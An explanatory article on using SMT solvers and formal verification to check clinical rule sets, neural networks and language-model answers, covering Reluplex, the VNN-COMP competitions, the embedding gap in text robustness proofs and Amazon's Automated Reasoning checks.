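# Formal verification and SMT solvers for language-model guardrails and clinical AI

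## What an SMT solver proves, and where it can sit around a language model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that hardware or software has a stated property. Engineers use it on processor designs, operating-system code and other systems in which a rare fault can be expensive. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers do much of the proving. These programs take a statement in logic and either find values that make it true or prove that no such values exist.

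Since 2024, several groups have placed these solvers around large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and inside clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. A language model can answer a patient's question fluently, with no guarantee that the answer is right. A solver gives guarantees, but only about formulas, so the guarantees for a combined system depend on who or what translates the problem into formulas and which part of the system those formulas describe.

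### Satisfiability and the theories added to it

The simplest case has only Boolean variables, which are either true or false. The formula "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true. The formula "p and not p" is unsatisfiable. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and no known method is fast on every formula (the problem is NP-complete). However, De Moura and Bjørner report in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications* that modern solvers for the Boolean case, called SAT solvers, can check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

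SMT extends Boolean satisfiability to numbers and other kinds of data. A theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤, and a specialised procedure reasons about them. Barrett and Tinelli's survey chapter, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, defines an SMT solver as any program that tries to determine whether formulas of some class are satisfiable in some theory. Three theories matter most for what follows.

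Linear arithmetic covers sums and comparisons in which a variable can be multiplied only by a constant. "Twice the dose is at most 400" is linear, but a formula for body mass index is not, because it divides weight by the square of height. Satisfiability in linear arithmetic is decidable over whole or real numbers, meaning some procedure always stops with the right answer. Non-linear arithmetic over the reals is also decidable but takes much more computation. Barrett and Tinelli note that it is undecidable over the whole numbers.

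Bit-vectors are fixed-width numbers, like those a processor stores. Adding 2³⁰ to itself gives 2³¹ in ordinary arithmetic but wraps round to −2³¹ in a signed 32-bit integer. A proof over bit-vectors catches this overflow, which a proof in ordinary arithmetic would miss. Z3, the Microsoft Research solver that appears most often in work on language models and clinical software, handles bit-vectors by turning every bit into a Boolean variable. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues write in *Z3 Internals (Draft)* that this method has worked well for 32-bit instructions but works less well for the 256-bit words used in smart contracts.

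Arrays model memory, tables and records through two operations, read and write. The two main axioms are that reading the position just written returns the new value, and reading any other position returns the old one. These are enough to state, for example, that updating a patient's weight does not change the allergy list. Formulas often mix arrays with arithmetic, and solvers handle this by requiring the separate procedures to agree on which shared variables are equal.

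### Proof by unsatisfiability

An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a formula. To prove that a safety property holds for every input, the engineer asserts that the property is false and runs the solver. If the result is unsatisfiable, no input violates the property, so it is proved. If the result is satisfiable, the values the solver found are a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails.

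Here is an invented example, with thresholds that are not medical guidance. A piece of software recommends metformin, a diabetes drug, according to two rules that use eGFR, a measure of kidney function in which lower numbers mean weaker kidneys:

- recommend metformin if the patient has diabetes and eGFR is at least 30;
- recommend metformin if the patient has diabetes, already takes metformin, and eGFR is above 25.

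The property is that the software never recommends metformin when eGFR is below 30. Write d for "has diabetes", t for "already takes it" and e for eGFR. The software recommends the drug when

(d ∧ e ≥ 30) ∨ (d ∧ t ∧ e > 25)

and the negated property adds the condition e < 30. In SMT-LIB, the common input language that Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, specify, the whole check takes a few lines:

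```
(declare-const d Bool)
(declare-const t Bool)
(declare-const e Int)
(assert (and (>= e 0) (<= e 150)))
(assert (or (and d (>= e 30))
            (and d t (> e 25))))
(assert (< e 30))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns "sat" and an example patient who has diabetes, already takes metformin and has an eGFR of 28. It could also have returned an eGFR of 26, 27 or 29. Anyone can confirm the fault by hand. At 28, the first rule does not apply but the second does, so the software recommends a drug that the property forbids.

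Changing the second threshold to "at least 30" makes the answer "unsat", because both ways of reaching a recommendation then require e ≥ 30, while the last assertion requires e < 30. This proves, without a list of test patients, that no combination of diabetes, current use and eGFR in the range leads to a recommendation when eGFR is below 30.

The repair makes the second rule redundant, since every patient it covers already falls under the first. Perhaps whoever wrote that rule chose 25 on purpose, so that people who tolerate the drug could stay on it a little longer. In that case the property was wrong, not the rules. The solver shows only that the rules and the property conflict, and which one to change is a medical question. If the specification, the formal statement of what must hold, is wrong, a proof that the rules satisfy it does not show that the rules are right.

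The solver combines a SAT solver with an arithmetic component. Suppose somebody sets the second threshold to 35 instead. The SAT solver first treats "e ≥ 30" and "e ≥ 35" as labels without numerical content, and it finds an assignment that fits the formula, with d, t and "e ≥ 35" true and "e ≥ 30" false. The arithmetic component rejects this assignment because no number is both at least 35 and below 30, and it derives the lemma "if e ≥ 35 then e ≥ 30". The SAT solver adds the lemma to the formula, searches again and finds no assignment that fits, so the original formula is unsatisfiable. De Moura and Bjørner point out that this process must end, because a formula contains finitely many comparisons and these can yield only finitely many lemmas.

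### What the answers are worth

A checker is logically sound if every property it declares proved holds. It is complete if it proves every property in its class that holds. A sound but incomplete checker sometimes fails to reach a verdict, which is a nuisance. The dangerous error in a clinic is a false-safe verdict, where an unsound checker declares that a property holds when it does not, as sometimes happens.

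Solvers give a third answer, "unknown", when they cannot settle a case. According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, in the documentation for cvc5, another widely used solver, this can mean that the procedure is incomplete for that kind of problem or that the solver hit a resource limit. Quantifiers in the formula, such as "for every" and "there exists", often cause trouble. Barrett and Tinelli explain that no general extension of a solver to formulas with quantifiers can keep the guarantee that it always finishes.

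A timeout or an "unknown" is no evidence that the property holds, and the software around the solver must report it as an abstention. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint by employees of Waymark, an organisation that provides care to Medicaid patients in the United States, describes a Z3-based verifier for clinical rules. During the evaluation, the verifier's code for interpreting Z3's output briefly reported a timeout as "holds". The team caught the error because it had established the right answers separately, and it fixed the code.

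A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than an "unsat" answer. The outsider can run the rules on the counterexample and confirm that the property fails. An "unsat" answer relies on the solver's own code, though some solvers, including cvc5, can output a proof for an independent program to verify. It also relies on the translation of the rules into formulas, which no solver checks. The Waymark team compared its verifier's results with those of an exhaustive search that used no solver. Such a search is feasible for small rule sets but gets harder as they grow.

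### Systems that change over time

The metformin rules map one patient to one recommendation. Software that follows a patient across visits has a state, and a fault may appear only after several visits. Engineers describe such a system with three formulas: I for the permitted starting states, T for the permitted steps from one state to the next, and P for the property that every reachable state must have. Suppose the invented software raises a kidney warning when eGFR drops below 30, and P requires the warning to stay up until a clinician clears it.

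Bounded model checking unrolls the system for a fixed number of steps k and searches for a run that ends badly:

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬P(xₖ)

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's values describe the faulty run visit by visit. If a faulty counter drops the warning after four steps, checks of up to three steps find nothing, and the check at four steps finds the fault. An unsatisfiable result therefore rules out faults only in runs up to the number of steps checked.

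k-induction can remove the bound. The engineer first shows, as above, that no run breaks P within the first k steps, and then that k + 1 good states in a row can never lead to a bad one:

T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ P(x₀) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ) ∧ ¬P(xₖ₊₁)

If this formula is also unsatisfiable, P holds in runs of any length. The method can fail to prove a true property because the second formula does not require x₀ to be a reachable state, so the solver may return a sequence that no real run contains. A larger k sometimes helps. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* puts a time limit on this step for that reason.

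### What Rice's theorem rules out

The objection that program verification is impossible rests on Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which describe what a program computes rather than how its text looks. It covers the non-trivial ones, which some programs have and others lack. For every such property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it. "Never recommends metformin below an eGFR of 30" is such a property, so no tool can decide it for all possible software.

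The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, or sound tools that sometimes return "unknown". It also does not apply to restricted classes of programs, such as finite rule sets. The metformin rules have no loops and no unbounded memory. With whole-number eGFR values from 0 to 150 and two Boolean facts, there are 151 × 4 = 604 possible patients, so a program could check them all. If eGFR were a real number, checking every case would be impossible, but the rules would still fall within linear real arithmetic, which is decidable.

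A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a billion combinations. A solver avoids checking each one by ruling out whole groups at a time, but for some formulas this fails and the running time increases sharply. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reports a mean of 3 milliseconds per item on small synthetic rule sets and notes that solving time grows with the state space.

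### Four things one can check

"Verified AI" can refer to proofs about quite different objects, and the phrase on its own gives no hint which.

One option is to apply the solver to the network itself. The network's weights define a mathematical function, so in principle a solver can take that function as a formula and search for an input that produces a forbidden output. Rice's theorem does not rule this out for a trained network of fixed size, just as it does not for the metformin rules. But the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and exact methods do not scale to large language models. The property is also hard to state, because "Never recommends metformin below 30" would have to become a condition on every string of text that amounts to such a recommendation.

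An output check tests a single answer without examining the network that produced it. If a chatbot tells a patient with an eGFR of 28 to start metformin, a checker can translate that answer into a formula and test it against a written policy. The result applies only to that answer. Another language model usually does the translation, which can be wrong even when the logic that follows is flawless. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue for such checks in *Position*, a conference paper on neural networks and logical constraints, because for many problems verifying a candidate answer takes far less computation than finding one. Their argument applies when somebody can specify hard constraints, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences.

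In the metformin example, the solver checks written rules, which are the easiest object to verify for all inputs. The solver proves the rules once, before deployment, and the proof stays valid until somebody edits them. The proof doesn't cover anything that bypasses the rules, so even a perfect rule layer can't protect a patient from advice that a language model sends without passing it through that layer.

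The last object is a proposed action. A language model working as an agent might submit an order for metformin to a record system. The order is already structured data, with a drug, a dose and a patient number, so it needs far less translation than free text. If the record supplies every value the rules mention, evaluating them is trivial and needs no solver. A solver is useful when a value is missing, such as the eGFR. The system then leaves e free, asserts that the order breaks the rule, and runs the check. "Unsat" means the order is safe whatever the eGFR is, and "sat" means the system should hold the order until someone measures it. Either way, the check relies on the record being correct, so an order can pass on an outdated eGFR of 45 even if the patient's current value is too low.

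### What ordinary guardrails offer instead

Most deployed language models have a different kind of protection. Developers write safety instructions into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, and add guardrails, components outside the model that check or block its inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. Others are language-model judges, which receive an answer or a rule set and return a verdict on it. All of these methods can handle open conversation, which no rule set covers.

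The evidence for these guardrails is a success rate on a sample. If a guardrail handles 1,000 randomly drawn test conversations without failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. This bound holds only if future conversations resemble the test set, and people trying to defeat a guardrail deliberately write conversations that don't.

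Kong and colleagues give the example of SATNet, a 2019 neural network that solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles resembling its training data, which started with 31 to 42 digits filled in. It solved only 3.2% of puzzles that started with 17 to 34 digits, although the rules were the same. They argue more generally that accuracy describes a distribution of cases, so even a model with 99.9% accuracy may be wrong in the case at hand. A certificate applies to that specific output. Sudoku suits this argument because its rules are complete and undisputed, which is rarely true of clinical rules.

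*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, which has not been peer reviewed, compares random testing, a solver-based verifier and GPT-5.5 as a judge on clinical rule sets. Each of its 832 synthetic items pairs a rule set with a safety property, and 612 of the properties fail. Random testing with 1,000 inputs per item missed 43 of these failures. The solver-based verifier and GPT-5.5 both found all 612 with no false alarms, and GPT-5.5 took 5.9 seconds per item.

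That last result contradicted the team's prediction that the verifier would detect more, as they acknowledge in the preprint. The solver's remaining advantages are its speed and the kind of evidence it returns. For each of the 220 sound rule sets, the verifier supplied a proof over the inputs or possible runs that its encoding covered, while the judge supplied a correct opinion. How much that difference matters depends on how often such opinions are wrong on rule sets outside the benchmark, which the experiment cannot settle. The judge also had an easier task than most guardrails, because it received the rules and the property clearly written out, while a deployed filter receives raw conversation. The team did not run any deployed filters.

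## Verifying the neural network itself

Each unit in a trained neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The weights stay fixed after training, so the weighted sums are linear constraints. Activation functions are harder to handle, and much of the work on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero.

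### From one unit to many

Take a network with a single unit, y = ReLU(2x − 1), where x lies between 0 and 1. Writing z for the weighted sum, the formula is

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ z = 2x − 1 ∧ ((z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ y = 0))

To prove that y is at most 1, the engineer adds the negated property, y > 1, and the solver tries both cases. If the unit is active (z ≥ 0), then y = 2x − 1, so y > 1 would require x > 1, which is outside the range of x. If it is inactive, y is 0 and can't exceed 1. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds for every real number x in the range.

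A second unit doubles the number of cases to four, and n units give up to 2ⁿ. Each case is a linear problem that a computer solves quickly, but 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Most of these cases never arise. If x lies between 0.6 and 1, then z is at least 0.2, so the unit is always active and the solver doesn't need to split it into cases. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds for each unit and split only where the bounds don't determine the sign of z. A narrower range of inputs determines the sign for more units, so the difficulty of a query depends on the region of inputs as well as the size of the network.

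### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

General-purpose solvers handle this splitting poorly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested several solvers on eight simple queries about two small networks, with a four-hour limit. Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, solved none. Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, and the slowest query took 93 seconds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from a wrong assignment and repeatedly corrects out-of-bounds variables. It also lets a unit's output temporarily mismatch its input, and splits the unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. The team often found that splitting about 10% of the units tightened the bounds enough to settle the rest.

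The test networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scored five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

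Katz and colleagues proved two properties on 42 networks each. Under both, the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved a third property, about distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on the other four. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, a fault that the developers planned to fix by retraining. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable. As with the metformin threshold of 25, people had to interpret the conflict that the solver found.

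The same paper states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given a guess about which units are active, checking the guess is a linear problem. It is NP-hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If p and q are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) equals 1 exactly when p or q is 1, and 1 − p stands for "not p". Extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A network can therefore encode any Boolean formula, so a method that verified every network quickly would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

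### The scale of networks in 2026

The best evidence on the current scale of neural network verification comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on shared networks and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 benchmarks.

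The most successful tools now rely on bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a range certain to contain every output. The output range can be too wide. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, each term in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds give a maximum of 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never active together. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0, and each half gives a maximum of 1. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses more precise linear bounds and runs the calculation on graphics processors.

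Here are some of the results, where "settled" means that the best tool either proved the property or found a counterexample:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

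Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what has been proved about a network. The image generators are by far the largest networks here, but they have only five inputs, each restricted to a small range. The competition also includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its queries range from changing one pixel to changing all of them. The CIFAR-100 result understates what the tools can do, because the benchmark excludes images that a basic method could already verify.

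Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one for α,β-CROWN. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verifiers use exact real numbers in their reasoning, while a deployed network uses rounded ones, so a result very close to a decision boundary can change with the software that runs the network. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in Reluplex meant its soundness was not guaranteed. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check.

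### Transformers

Language models are transformers, and their central attention operation doesn't fit the ReLU encoding. Attention compares words by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, so the constraints are no longer linear. It then applies the softmax function, which uses exponentials to turn the resulting scores into weights. Verifiers approximate these steps with bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true values, and the imprecision can grow from layer to layer.

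Some of the road-image generators in the 2026 competition contain transformers, but the benchmark designed to test transformer verification uses two networks that classify small images. They have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, to make verification easier. The networks label only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out methods for reaching the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two older models. Its certificates cover the behaviour of attention heads, the components that weigh words against each other, which is narrower than certifying that an answer is safe.

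The Waymark team tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as a judge of clinical rules and ran it on the team's own hardware. It has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as the larger of those two image classifiers and over 100 times as many as the largest road-image generator. The team's preprint, *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, gives this gap as a reason for verifying explicit rules instead.

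Chatbots are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because they run their networks repeatedly. The competition's image classifiers run once per image, but a chatbot runs its network once for every token (a word or part of a word) and adds each chosen token to the input for the next run. A proof about a 200-token answer would have to cover 200 linked copies of the network, much like the unrolled runs in bounded model checking.

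A literature review by Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, gives a similar picture of the field. They screened 916 papers and selected 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. They found that the studies concentrate on small or medium-sized networks, often use narrow benchmarks and rarely reach real-world validation. Only seven explicitly discuss their limitations. Although the search terms included "large language model" and "transformer", only one of the 46 studies concerns chatbots. Its method monitors whether a conversation follows a prescribed protocol rather than verifying a network, and it needs a separate component to turn each message into structured data.

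The review searched four digital libraries and required terms such as "safety-critical", so it probably missed many papers on transformer robustness. Its conclusion about size still agrees with the competition results.

### Robustness and meaning

The ACAS Xu properties were easy to state because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. A single pixel has no such plain meaning, and neither does one coordinate of a text embedding (the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside a model). Researchers therefore usually prove robustness, which requires only that small changes to an input don't change the result. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ.

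Proof time rises quickly with δ. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness globally by comparing two copies of the network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but succeeded only for small networks.

This property makes sense for images, since changing every pixel by an invisible amount should not change what the picture shows, but it does not carry over as directly to text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest distance at which a transformer stays robust, and argues that such a certificate removes the worry about synonym substitutions within that distance. This holds for any synonym whose embedding falls inside the region, but the certificate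 doesn't establish which sentences fall inside it.

An embedding model may place "take metformin with food" and "do not take metformin with food" close together because they share nearly all their words, and place a paraphrase of the first, such as "have your diabetes tablet at mealtimes", further away. If the verified region contains the first two sentences, a robustness proof guarantees that the classifier treats an instruction and its opposite alike. The proof does not cover a paraphrase that falls outside the region. Much of the region may also correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample found there may not be something a person could type.

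Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They propose building regions from actual variants of a sentence, instead of using a cube or ball of fixed size around it, and measuring how well each region matches the intended meaning. In their experiments, part of the improvement came from choosing a better region size and part from a more precise shape. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* provides some evidence that shape matters. In a test on BERT-tiny with three sets of five paraphrases, certificates for a more structured region distinguished attention heads that certificates for ordinary balls could not.

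### A small medical classifier

Casadio and others applied their method to two sentence classifiers, which are now a benchmark in the competition. One detects when people ask whether they are talking to a robot. The other uses a dataset of medical queries and addresses harmful advice from medical chatbots. A small verified classifier could screen messages before they reach a larger model.

Each classifier has about 4,000 parameters, with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. To produce a query, the group took a sentence from the positive class and generated variants of it by altering characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite it. It then converted the variants into embeddings with the model Sentence-BERT and computed the smallest box that contained them all. The property to verify is that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the positive class.

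The competition used 1,080 of these queries across the two classifiers, with a limit of 20 seconds each. The totals that Ladner and colleagues report imply that α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unsettled in the whole main track and that at least 92 of those belonged to other benchmarks, so it settled at least 963 of the 1,080, or 89%. That 89% includes counterexamples as well as proofs, so the share of boxes with a proof may be considerably lower.

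Even a proof for every box would be a modest guarantee, because it would cover the classifier's 4,000 parameters but not Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that produces the embeddings. A patient's wording could also fall outside the box. Since all the queries concern positive sentences, a classifier that called everything positive would pass them all, so developers still need ordinary accuracy tests. For medical image models, some groups check the written report against its own findings instead of verifying the network. This avoids the embedding gap but introduces the problem of translating text.

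### Whether the limit could move

The practical limit of verification has risen considerably since 2017. Some ACAS Xu queries then took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The problem is still NP-complete, but better bounds and faster hardware made these particular networks manageable. Newer tools also handle attention and other operations that Reluplex did not support. The largest network verified today is therefore probably not a permanent limit.

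Developers can also use certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. For one such classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the competition report lists an accuracy of 83.5% on unaltered images and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and provably continues to label correctly when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 reached 57.2% accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of unaltered images correctly, so certified networks are currently much less accurate. Verification is also still slow. Across six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each.

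Another way to handle larger networks is to accept a weaker guarantee. The competing tool NNV offers a statistical method that scales better but gives only probabilistic results. These may be useful, but they lack the certainty over all inputs that was the reason for using a verifier.

Exact verification is already realistic for a small network with a few measured inputs, such as a risk score based on blood pressure and kidney function, and the property to be verified can refer directly to those measurements. Faster bound propagation would help with the size of a chatbot's network, but not with the difficulty of stating the property.

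## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks for chatbot answers

A company that runs a chatbot usually can't verify the network behind it, but it can check each answer before a customer sees it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a solver-based tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). It is part of Guardrails, a set of filters that customers can add to language models on AWS's Bedrock platform. AWS announced a preview on 3 December 2024 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. The tool became generally available on 6 August 2025.

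ARc's Policy Model Creator turns a written policy into logical rules once, before deployment. Its Answer Verifier then translates each chatbot answer into logic and tests it against those rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes and tests both parts. Nearly all of the researchers work at AWS.

### From a policy document to rules

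Their running example is an invented policy for admission to a park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, and any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

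The Policy Model Creator splits a document into passages, and a language model looks for statements in each passage that it can express in logic. It declares typed variables, such as a Boolean for "low season" or a real number for the fee, and attaches a description in English to each one. It then writes rules over these variables in SMT-LIB. Two of the rules for the park are:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
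(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)
```

The arrow means "if … then", so the top line sets the low-season fee. The bottom line limits credits to half the discounted fee. If the model writes invalid SMT-LIB, the system sends back the error and prompts the model to fix it.

The system then combines the passages. Two passages may use different names for one concept, so the system computes an embedding for each variable and merges variables whose embeddings are close together. If a clinical policy distinguishes eGFR at diagnosis from current eGFR, the system could wrongly merge the two, and every later proof would then be about a rule that isn't in the policy.

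Experts can vet the rules in three ways. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Experts can also read the rules in SMT-LIB or in structured English, which is produced from fixed templates, without a language model that could introduce errors. Finally, they can run tests. If a question and answer written by an expert give an unexpected result, the fault may lie in the rules or in the translation of the answer. The solver can also generate scenarios directly from the rules. These need no translation, so if an expert disagrees with the outcome, the rules are at fault.

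People can check a small policy, such as a park's, by reading every rule, but this doesn't work for a long document. The Policy Model Creator produced 600 datatypes, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from 274 pages. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that policies of this size are hard for people to vet.

### Translating each answer several times

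The Answer Verifier turns an answer into pairs of premises and conclusions. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50 and the conclusion isEntryAllowed. A longer answer can yield several pairs, and the solver checks each pair separately.

To catch wrong translations, several language models, three by default, translate the same text independently. The solver then compares the results by meaning. It can recognise that "age > 65" and "not (age ≤ 65)" are the same condition, which a comparison of the text would miss. For a pair with premise P and conclusion C, the confidence score is the share of translations T that satisfy two conditions:

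T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". The second condition is needed because a translation that rules out P would imply "if P then C" for any C. If two models translate an answer as "entry not allowed" and one as "entry allowed", the Answer Verifier returns both versions, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, it proceeds to a logical verdict only when all three models agree.

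Agreement makes a translation more credible but doesn't prove it correct, since three models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The comparison also covers only the answer, so if the policy model contains a wrong rule, even faithful translations will be tested against it.

### The seven findings

For each claim, the Answer Verifier returns one of seven findings. In the table, M stands for the rules of the policy model.

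| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | Text or translation exceeds a size limit | No verdict |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | No verdict, because the models disagree on the meaning |
| NoTranslations | The policy has no suitable variables | No verdict, because the policy doesn't cover the text |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the policy |
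| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The conclusion must be false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The conclusion must be true |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P implies neither C nor ¬C | The conclusion may be true or false |

The solver establishes Valid by negating the conclusion and checking for an "unsat" result, as in the metformin example. It must test for Impossible first, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion, including false ones.

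An Impossible finding often points to a fault in the rules. In a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, a passenger asked for a refund because they were denied boarding and their flight operated without them. One extracted rule refused refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted refunds to anyone denied boarding. Together, these rules imply that no such passenger can exist. The document listed denied boarding as an exception in a later passage, but the Policy Model Creator did not connect it to the general rule.

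### A budget of $35.40

In the park example, a visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that it isn't. The reply is right if the visitor has no credits. The low-season fee is $37.50, the 40% discount reduces it to $22.50, and the processing fee brings it to $32.50. With tax, the visitor pays $35.75.

Using credits reduces the discount but lowers the total cost of the visit. The 25% discount reduces $37.50 to $28.125, and the processing fee raises it to $38.125. The visitor buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125 before tax. Adding 10% tax brings the total to $35.3375, which is within the budget.

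The finding is therefore Satisfiable, and the Answer Verifier returns two scenarios, one where the visitor has 15 credits and gets in, and one where they have none and don't. A visitor would probably call the chatbot's reply wrong, because buying credits is their own choice. The encoding treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, which leads to the milder label.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two Anthropic language models, both approved the chatbot's reply when the team used them as judges. Each calculated $35.75 and dismissed credits because the discount was smaller, without working out the total. The solver's developers chose this example, so it favours the solver.

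Whether the chatbot is right also depends on how one reads the policy. The calculation applies the tax to what the visitor spends. If the tax applied instead to the $38.125 admission fee, the total with 15 credits would be $35.94, no other number of credits would bring the total below $35.75, and the chatbot would be right. "Final expense" could mean either amount, and the solver can't determine which is intended.

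### Results on ConditionalQA-logic

The main experiment builds on ConditionalQA, Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov's set of questions about long documents, in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. An and colleagues took 377 correct answers and 14 questions with no answer in the documents. They then made 172 wrong answers by removing a necessary condition from a correct answer, negating its claim or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 563 items from 59 documents. Nobody vetted the policy models for this test. Each method judged every item three times, making 1,689 decisions.

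The table compares ARc with several alternatives. Recall is the share of correct answers that a method approves, and precision is the share of its approvals that are correct. "Measured soundness" is the paper's own metric.

| Method | Measured soundness | Recall | Precision | Right / wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 169 / 10 |
| ARc, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% | 191 / 14 |
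| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 317 / 27 |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 366 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 97.9% | 35.4% | 92.0% | 400 / 35 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 622 / 49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 976 / 118 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% | 75 / 1 |

Extended thinking lets the model reason at length before giving a verdict. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers sampled from a model. Like ARc, LINC translates text into logic, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, while ARc failed in 5.

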